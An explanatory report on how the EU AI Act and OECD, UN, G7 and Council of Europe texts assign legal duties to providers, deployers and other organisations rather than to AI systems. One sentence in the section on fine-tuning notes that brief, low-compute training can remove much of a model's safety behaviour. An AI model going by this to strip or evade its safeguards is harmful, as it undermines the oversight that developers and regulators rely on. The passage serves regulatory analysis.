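# Whether AI regulations assign duties to AI systems or to the organisations behind them

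## What does it mean to put a legal duty on an AI system rather than on an organisation?

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies, public bodies and individuals build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and whose provisions take effect in stages. Such laws often describe the AI system itself. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 12, on record-keeping, begins, "High-risk AI systems shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Because the grammatical subject is the AI system, a reader could easily conclude that the EU has placed a legal duty on the software.

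Under the EU AI Act, the duty falls on the provider rather than the AI system, because Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The main AI statutes and bills elsewhere also bind people and organisations, however they phrase the requirement. Lawmakers disagree instead about which fact should trigger a rule and whether the rule should describe a product or a company's conduct.

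### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents to find a usable definition. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them.

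An AI system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as an interface for inputs and outputs, standing instructions, filters, and perhaps a database to search. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems in roughly the same way. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system.

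The distinction between model and system matters because the Act attaches different duties to each. Under the definitions Sun and colleagues propose, a company that trains a model further on its own data changes the model, while a company that rewrites the standing instructions changes only the system. Courts have begun to consider this distinction. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material.

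An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude the job of running an office vending machine, which meant choosing stock, setting prices and making a profit. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

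The AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the omission as deliberate, since the Act's definition of an AI system already allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats agents as AI systems, but its reason is that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model (one that can perform many distinct tasks and fit into many products) and has some form of interface.

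### Why an order to a machine has no one to obey it

If a legislature ordered the vending-machine agent itself to keep records or pay a fine, the agent would need legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings have this status by being human. Companies, governments and other bodies have it because the law grants it, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) lists some more unusual holders: temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. A state could also grant it to AI systems, but none had as of November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a humanoid robot a citizen, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt.

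A fine cannot be enforced against an AI system without legal personality, because the system owns no money that a court could seize and nobody can sue it. If the system's logging code is missing, a company's engineers have to write it. Like an AI system, a company cannot be imprisoned, but it owns assets, and its decisions are made by people who can change what it does and would rather not lose those assets.

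Granting AI systems legal personality would not fix this by itself. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the damage it causes, which is "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. It is also hard to say who would owe the duty, because developers copy, merge and delete AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the questions of which of several running copies is the legal person and whose obligations survive when two systems merge. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the threat of losing property might deter an AI that owned some, but this is a proposal for future law. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could grant AI personality, that none is required to, and that all should refrain for now.

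Existing law works without placing duties on AI systems. Software already makes trades on people's behalf, and Chesterman explains that when an algorithm errs, the law treats it as an extension of the person using it, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The AI Act similarly defines providers and deployers in terms that exclude AI systems. Under Article 3 in the European Commission's text, each is a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A deployer is any such person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

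### The four parts of a rule

A phrase like "AI systems shall" combines four decisions, and separating them clears up most of the confusion about who owes what. The first is who bears the duty, meaning the person or organisation that the law orders to do something and can punish for not doing it. The second is the trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply. The third is the content, or what the rule requires, which may be a product feature, a procedure or a document. The fourth is what the sanction affects, such as the duty-bearer's money or the product itself.

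This way of dissecting rules is older than AI law. In *The Analysis of Norms*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright separated the subjects of a prescription from its content and its condition of application, and held that every prescription also has a sanction. Social scientists have since developed institutional grammar, a similar method for coding legal texts. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) has one slot for the actor, who may be an individual or a corporate body, and another for the animate or inanimate object that receives the action. Other slots hold the conditions and the "or else", which is the consequence of breaking the rule. In a stock example from *IG Parser* (2025), which presents software for this kind of coding, the rule is that drivers must halt, and the drivers are the actor.

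Coded this way, Article 12 of the AI Act names no actor. An AI system is neither an individual nor a corporate body, so it counts as an object, and the reader has to find the actor in Article 16. Together, the two articles require the provider of a system classified as high-risk to ensure that the system is technically able to record events automatically. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it. Neither article applies yet; they start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

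A related duty, to retain the logs, falls on two organisations. Article 16 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 in the European Commission's text requires the deployer to keep those under its control for at least six months.

A fine takes money from a company, but some sanctions act on the AI system itself. Under the Act, a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall means that a system deployers already have is returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Gardhouse and colleagues add that authorities can in some circumstances ask third parties to cut customers' technical connection to a system. These measures harm the provider, and may harm a blameless customer whose tool stops working, but they do not punish the software.

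Measures against a product can also leave the underlying model unchanged. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The ban applied to the service, and OpenAI restored access after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may by then have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not address.

A rule is artifact-centred if its trigger or content is a property of a model or system, and actor-centred if its trigger or content is a property or activity of a person or organisation. Both kinds of rule place the duty on a person or organisation, and a single article can contain both kinds of content. For example, Article 16 requires the provider to make its system meet technical standards, which is artifact-centred content, and to run a quality management system, which is actor-centred content.

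### One requirement, three triggers

The three drafts below all state the same invented requirement, that an AI system must keep a log of its actions for six months. In each draft, the company that sells the system bears the duty.

- Model-based: the company shall ensure that the system keeps logs if training the system's model took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).
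- Use-based: the company shall ensure that the system keeps logs if it markets the system for screening job applicants.
- Entity-based: the company shall ensure that the system keeps logs if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year.

All three triggers resemble ones in real rules or proposals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) traces the figure of 10^26 to an executive order by President Biden and gives 10^25 as the AI Act's equivalent. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, had a use-based trigger and would have covered AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or a job. The $1 billion threshold comes from sample statutory language in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which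 proposes that the law on the most advanced AI cover large developers because of those companies' characteristics and spending.

Four imaginary products show how far the drafts diverge.

| Product | Model-based draft | Use-based draft | Entity-based draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's chatbot, running on its biggest model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same laboratory's coding agent, running on a small model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
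| A ten-person firm's tool for ranking job applicants, running on a small model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A ten-person firm's travel-booking agent, running on the laboratory's biggest model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Wherever the table shows coverage, the seller owes the duty and must keep the same log. The drafts differ only in what triggers the duty, yet no two cover the same products and none covers all four. Under the model-based draft, the tiny firm selling the travel-booking agent owes the duty because of computation that the laboratory paid for. A drafter who disliked that result could bind the laboratory instead, but that would also change who owes the duty, and the laboratory might never see the logs.

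A law can also combine a trigger of one kind with content of another. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which a statute applies to any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and then regulates the developer's wider conduct, including its internal governance and its precautions against sabotage by staff. The trigger is a property of a model, but much of the content concerns a company, so neither "model-based" nor "entity-based" fully describes the law. The California report describes the designer's task as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations", and most of the thresholds it then cites measure models.

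### Medicines and banks

One of the two older regulatory traditions behind these choices is product law, which checks the product itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe US rules for medicines as applying primarily to a particular drug or line of drugs, whoever makes it. This approach suits an industry in which development is slow and changes little from year to year. It also suits products that do not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does after shipping them.

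Banking law, by contrast, mainly supervises the firm. Many financial institutions face different requirements depending on features such as their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reason is that a bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Checking each product once would miss that danger. The two acknowledge that the difference is one of emphasis, since consumer protection law also applies to what banks sell. In both traditions, the legal duty falls on a company.

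The AI Act is based mainly on product law. Its high-risk rules follow the EU's approach to product safety, in which the provider puts the system through a conformity assessment before sale and then affixes the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. California and New York have since passed laws on advanced AI. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret these laws as basing heightened duties less on the technology itself and more on characteristics of the developer.

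Which tradition fits better probably depends on the AI. A chatbot that its maker runs and keeps altering for millions of users has a lot in common with a bank's services. A tool for ranking job applicants that a small firm sells and rarely updates is closer to a medicine. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose their scheme for such narrow systems. Agents are harder to place because their risks depend on their tools and permissions, which a customer may grant long after any assessment of the product.

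## Who has to comply with the EU AI Act, and what decides it?

Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set out its requirements for high-risk systems, but most of their sentences don't specify who must act. In the European Commission's text, *Article 8* begins "High-risk AI systems shall comply". Under *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, systems shall achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and shall be "as resilient as possible" to errors. Accuracy figures "shall be declared" in the instructions for use and protective measures "shall be taken", but the article doesn't specify by whom. The only body it names as having a duty is the European Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks.

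Like the record-keeping rule in Article 12, Article 15 does not name who must comply. That is the provider, whom Article 16(a) makes responsible for every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. This keeps the product specification the same whichever company has to meet it, so the legislature does not need a second version of Article 15 if another company takes over as provider. The disadvantage is that a company cannot tell from Article 15 alone whether it has to comply. It also has to work through the definitions, the classification rules and Article 25, which can move the provider's role from one company to another.

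### Providers, deployers and the lesser roles

The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Inference separates AI from software that only carries out rules a programmer wrote. A general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many products. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping do not count until they reach the market.

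The definition of a provider includes an organisation that has a system developed for it, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A hospital that pays a contractor to build a triage tool and then runs it under the hospital's name is therefore the provider, even though its staff wrote none of the code. It is also the deployer, because it uses the tool under its own authority. An organisation's role depends on what it does with a particular system, so it can hold two roles for one system and a different role for the next product it buys.

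Three lesser roles exist mainly so that someone within reach of European authorities checks the paperwork.

- An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of someone established outside it. Under Article 23 it must first verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment, drawn up the technical documentation and affixed the CE marking.
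- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available. Article 24 gives it a lighter version of the same check.
- An authorised representative acts for a provider under a written mandate. Article 22 requires providers outside the EU to appoint one for their high-risk systems, and the representative keeps documents ready for the authorities.

None of the three has to make the system accurate or secure. The provider remains responsible for the design, but the three must hold back any system they have reason to think does not comply.

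An organisation based outside the EU may still have to comply with the Act. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The exclusions depend mostly on activities. For example, the Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The exemption can therefore cover a private contractor's system, but not a defence ministry's system that also serves civilian purposes.

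A company's size affects how it complies with the Act, but not whether it has to. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, submit simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. They must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires, so a ten-person firm selling a high-risk system has the same basic duties as a multinational.

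### What the system is for

A few duties apply whatever a system does. For example, all providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The heavier duties apply when a system counts as high-risk, which depends largely on its intended purpose.

The provider sets a system's intended purpose through the instructions, the technical documentation, and any promotional or sales material. Because sales material counts, a company that advertises a tool to recruiters should not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by advising in the manual against using it for recruitment.

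Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices or lifts, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, border control and access to essential services such as credit.

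Under Article 6, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a provider can argue that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Software that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify, but a system never qualifies if it profiles people. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can demand the documentation.

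The company that would bear the duties therefore has considerable influence over whether they arise. This is reasonable because the maker of a simple text tool cannot prepare for every use customers might invent, and a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy only makes sense in relation to some purpose. The weakness is that a provider can describe its product narrowly while expecting customers to use it more widely. Article 9 requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that are already high-risk, and such misuse does not itself make a system high-risk.

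The Omnibus limits the provider's influence in two places. First, a part of a system still also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, regardless of anyone's intentions. Second, a new prohibition in Article 5, which the Omnibus applies from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant for this, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material.

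### How much computation went into the model

The duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and have a different trigger. Articles 53 and 55 state them more directly, naming the providers first and then listing what they must do. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

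Systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone trains a better model, so a company could find it hard to know whether its own model meets it. Article 51 adds a fixed threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

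A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities whatever its intended purpose, even if its developer sells it only for writing recipes. When a hiring tool uses a large model, the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk systems both apply, and they may bind different companies.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate legal role for fine-tuners, so the question is when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new model.

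The European Commission proposed a numerical test in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations uses about one three-thousandth of the original computation, which is far below the threshold.

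The company making the change may not know the original figure, because developers often keep it secret. If the company cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute one third of a standard threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company whose change to one of these other models exceeds the one-third threshold has duties only for that change, such as documenting it and the new training data.

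The test is easy to apply and excludes nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. But computation is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A short round of training that uses little computation can remove much of a model's safety behaviour, and the company that did it would not become the model's provider under this test. The guidelines also do not bind courts, so a judge could decide differently who counts as a provider.

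### When a customer becomes the provider of a system

The Act has no numerical test for systems. Under Article 25, in the European Commission's text, a customer, distributor or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that lends to individuals could therefore be either a customer or a provider.

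| What the bank does | Its role | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a bought credit-scoring system as the instructions describe | Deployer | It changes nothing |
| Puts its own brand on that system | Provider | The name on the system |
| Retrains the system in a way the supplier's assessment allowed for | Deployer | The supplier planned for the change |
| Retrains the system in a way the assessment did not allow for, affecting its compliance | Provider | Substantial modification |
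| Turns a tool for summarising letters into a credit scorer | Provider | Change of purpose |

The two rows on retraining may describe identical work by the bank's engineers. A modification is substantial only if the supplier did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The bank's role therefore depends partly on what the supplier wrote before the sale. The bank can check this in advance, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list any changes the supplier planned at the time of the assessment.

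The branding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. A supplier and a bank can clearly agree on who does the work and who pays for it, but it is less clear whether their contract would also prevent an authority from treating the bank as the provider.

A separate rule covers AI built into regulated products. If a medical device manufacturer buys a diagnostic system that serves as a safety component and sells the device under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the provider of that system.

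### A bank that repurposes a bought tool

The following example illustrates the last row of the table, leaving aside the date on which these rules start to apply. Suppose a software company markets an assistant for summarising customers' letters and emails, which is not a high-risk use. A bank buys the assistant, connects it to account records, rewrites its standing instructions and uses it to score loan applicants. Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply, because scoring people from their financial records is profiling.

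The bank is now the provider of a high-risk system. It must make sure the scorer is accurate enough for lending decisions, keeps logs and allows human oversight. It must also write the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment (an internal check for credit scoring), and then affix the CE marking and register the system. The bank is also still the deployer, so it must follow Article 26 and, because it is scoring borrowers, assess the effects on their fundamental rights under Article 27.

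The bank may already have done part of this work. Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 17 lets financial institutions meet most of the duty to run a quality management system by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules cover how the company runs itself. The bank still needs AI-specific procedures for the requirements about the scorer, which are managing its risks, monitoring it after launch and reporting serious incidents.

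The bank's role did not depend on how much engineering it did. If it had also fine-tuned the assistant's underlying model on its loan records, it would almost certainly have used much less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The bank would then be the provider of the system but not of the model, and the model's developer would keep its own duties.

A harder case is a loan officer who changes nothing in the assistant but types in applicants' details and asks for a score. Article 25 applies to those who "modify the intended purpose" of a system, and Article 3 defines that purpose as whatever the provider specifies. The sensible reading is that a customer modifies the purpose by adopting a new one for the system, because on a strict reading no customer could ever modify it and the rule would have no effect. Whether one employee's improvised use is enough remains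 open, so a bank would be wise to forbid it.

### What the original supplier still owes

Once the bank takes over, the software company stops being the provider of that specific system, though it remains the provider of the assistant that it sells to everyone else. The bank will need its help, because the bank does not know how the company built and tested the product. The original Act already required the first provider to cooperate closely. In the amended Article 25(2), the European Union specified what this includes where relevant:

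- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The supplier can still protect its trade secrets. It can also avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, and suppliers of general office tools have good reason to include it. The bank would then owe all of a provider's duties without any right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. Two points support the exception. A supplier that warned its customers should not bear the burden when they ignore the warning, and a bank that cannot get the documentation may have to abandon the plan. The exception is of little use to suppliers of systems that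 were high-risk from the start, since customers don't need to change them to make them high-risk.

The bank might rely on Article 25(4) instead. This requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that prohibited high-risk use. The software company would reply that the exception in Article 25(2) would be worthless if the bank could get the same help through Article 25(4). Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording does not settle which is right.

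The Omnibus added AI models to the list in Article 25(4), so the rule may also cover the developer of the model inside the assistant, a company the bank has never dealt with. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles fixed in the Act. This mismatch grows when customers assemble agents from several companies' parts.

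The rules on fines also have a gap. The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of offences, but it refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". Article 3 defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that supplies only a software tool may be none of these, so an authority might struggle to fine it for refusing to make the written agreement it has a duty to make.

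### Human oversight by design and by staffing

The Act divides human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 sets requirements for the product, so the provider has to meet them. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

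Article 26 governs how the deployer organises its use of the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

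The provider has to supply a means of stopping the system, and the deployer has to employ someone who is able and allowed to use it. If a bank buys a credit scorer and doesn't change it, the provider is responsible for a missing override function. The bank is responsible if the override works but the bank forbids junior staff to use it and has nobody senior watching. A bank that has turned another tool into a credit scorer is responsible for both the override and the staffing.

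Some failures are harder to assign. Suppose an employee approves hundreds of the system's recommendations a day and never rejects one. The provider may have warned about automation bias and the deployer may have trained the employee, yet the oversight is close to worthless. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may supervise. A deployer's duties also depend heavily on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions leave the deployer with little to follow.

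Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may waive this for the police and border authorities. This product design rule therefore also affects how many staff the deployer needs.

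### When the duties start

Almost none of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus, which the European Union published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July and rewrote Article 113. Under the new text, the rules on classification, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

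Older guides give earlier dates. A copy of the Commission's questions and answers from October 2025 gives 2 August 2027 for the full roll-out (European Commission, 2025), but the Commission now expects the main milestones to be complete by 2 August 2028, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the European Union attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and governments that were slow to set up national authorities.

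Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so a bank that turned its letter-summarising tool into a credit scorer today would not yet take on the duties in Article 16. The supplier would not yet owe the bank the help described in Article 25(2).

Under the amended Article 111, systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 extends this exemption to further units of the same "type and model", provided that at least one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before the rules start. That phrase suits physical products such as lifts better than software that its maker updates every week, and the recital does not explain which updates would count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Private companies have no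 such deadline. A bank that puts its credit scorer into service in November 2027 can use it without these duties until its design changes significantly, while a competitor that launches its own identical scorer a month later has to meet all of them.

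## Where do OECD, UN and Council of Europe texts place responsibility?

The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich member countries, adopted the Recommendation in 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. It also defines the people and organisations behind AI systems, but EU lawmakers and most others who borrowed from the OECD left that definition out.

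### The OECD's two definitions

Like the AI Act, the Recommendation defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It defines AI actors as "those who play an active role" in a system's lifecycle, including any company or person that deploys or operates AI. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through building, testing and operation to retirement.

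The OECD's definition of an AI actor depends on its definition of an AI system, and so does its accountability principle. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles. Under the same principle, they should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable and manage risks at every phase of the lifecycle. Principle 1.4, on safety, begins "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe" but does not identify who should ensure this. Principle 1.5 assigns that responsibility to AI actors, much as Article 16 of the AI Act makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements in Article 15.

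However, Article 16 covers only the provider, while principle 1.5 covers every AI actor according to its role and the context. Suppose a bank's credit scorer wrongly rejects an applicant. The firm that prepared the training data, the model's developer, the software vendor and the bank are all AI actors, and the loan officer who runs the scorer probably is too. The applicant is only a "stakeholder", a wider category that includes anyone an AI system affects. The Recommendation does not divide the blame among the actors.

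The breadth of the OECD's term "AI actor" has some advantages. It could cover a company that supplies only a software tool, which may not be any of the "operators" that the AI Act lists. In 2024 the OECD also added that AI actors should have safeguards against intentional or unintentional misuse and against uses outside a system's intended purpose. That would cover the loan officer who uses a tool for summarising letters to improvise a credit score, a case that the AI Act leaves unclear.

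The OECD "recommends" its AI principles to the governments that adhere to the text and "calls on" AI actors to follow them too. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the text as applying mainly to government in its entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*. This is correct in that only governments have made a commitment, but the principles mostly describe what AI actors should do.

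### What lawmakers borrowed

The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle. Its definition of AI actors has spread less widely, at least in binding law. The EU AI Act instead defines providers, deployers and some lesser roles. Colorado's 2024 AI statute uses a definition of an AI system very similar to the OECD's but assigns duties to developers and deployers. South Korea's AI Basic Act also has a similar definition and assigns duties to AI businesses.

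Voluntary texts were more likely to refer to AI actors. The US standards agency NIST adopted both OECD definitions in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, wrote its own description of AI systems in 2021 but used a definition of AI actors much like the OECD's.

This is probably because the two definitions have different consequences. Agreeing on a definition of an AI system commits countries to little, because it only establishes what a text covers. A definition of roles determines who pays for compliance and whom a regulator can fine, and "AI actors" is too broad for that. If four companies and a loan officer are all responsible for the same failure, a regulator still needs a rule for choosing among them.

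The OECD has since divided the actors more finely. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which sorts companies into three groups by activity:

- suppliers of inputs, including data, code, computing power and capital
- companies that design, build, deploy or operate AI systems
- companies in any industry that use AI systems in their business

A company can belong to all three groups. The guidance covers harm that a company might cause or contribute to, and harm directly linked to the company through its business relationships. A venture capital fund that finances a maker of credit-scoring software should therefore look into the software's risks, although the AI Act gives investors as such no role.

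Most of the OECD's recommendations here concern what companies do. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track and report the results, and help remedy any harm done. The OECD leaves each company to identify its own priority risks so that the guidance does not go out of date, and calls this approach "risk-agnostic". OECD Watch, a civil society network, was disappointed that the text does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The criticism seems fair because, although a list would become outdated, companies without one have considerable freedom to overlook the risks that are most expensive to fix.

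### Agents and the G7 code

The OECD has not written separate duties for AI agents. Its descriptive paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines how other publications define agents and maps the common features onto the OECD's definition of an AI system. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post about the paper, distinguishes AI agents, which use tools to pursue specific goals, from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer. Because the paper treats agents as AI systems, anyone who plays an active role in building or running an agent is already an AI actor under the 2019 Recommendation.

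The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, took a narrower approach in October 2023 with its *International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The voluntary code lists eleven actions, including testing systems before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limits, and protecting them against theft. It is addressed to organisations and much of it concerns their conduct, but whether it applies depends on the technology they develop. It covers "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" but sets no computing threshold or revenue figure, so developers largely judge for themselves whether they are included.

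In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven legal and policy frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) object that this trigger conflates a model's capability with its ability to act. They argue that a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a small, older model becomes highly agentic once someone runs it in a loop and lets it write to a database. The code would then focus on the wrong company, because the risk comes from whoever granted the database access.

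They are right about that risk, but the G7 also had other risks in mind. A very capable model could help someone build a weapon just by producing text, and its developer is best placed to prevent that. The objection is stronger against relying on the code alone, because the code does not cover a company that connects a small model to a customer's database. That company is still an AI actor under the OECD Recommendation.

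### The UN's audience is mostly governments

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It addresses those states both as lawmakers and as AI actors that build and use systems, and it also offers ethical guidance to companies and other AI actors. Under the Recommendation, states writing AI laws should take into account that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and that AI systems should not receive legal personality.

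Later UN texts rely more heavily on governments. In resolution 78/265 of March 2024, the General Assembly called on member states and, "where applicable", other stakeholders to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. This call is addressed to whoever uses a system, although the test concerns the system itself. The resolution merely encourages private companies to follow the law that already applies to them.

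*Governing AI for Humanity*, which a UN advisory body of outside experts published in September 2024, is mainly about institutions. Its seven recommendations include a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of the seven would place a duty on a company. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026.

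The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report for member states that same month. Its mandate was to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it could describe gaps in responsibility but not say which organisation should fill them. The report describes AI systems similarly to the OECD, but adds "actions" to the list of outputs. The addition suits agents, which send emails and run code as well as making recommendations.

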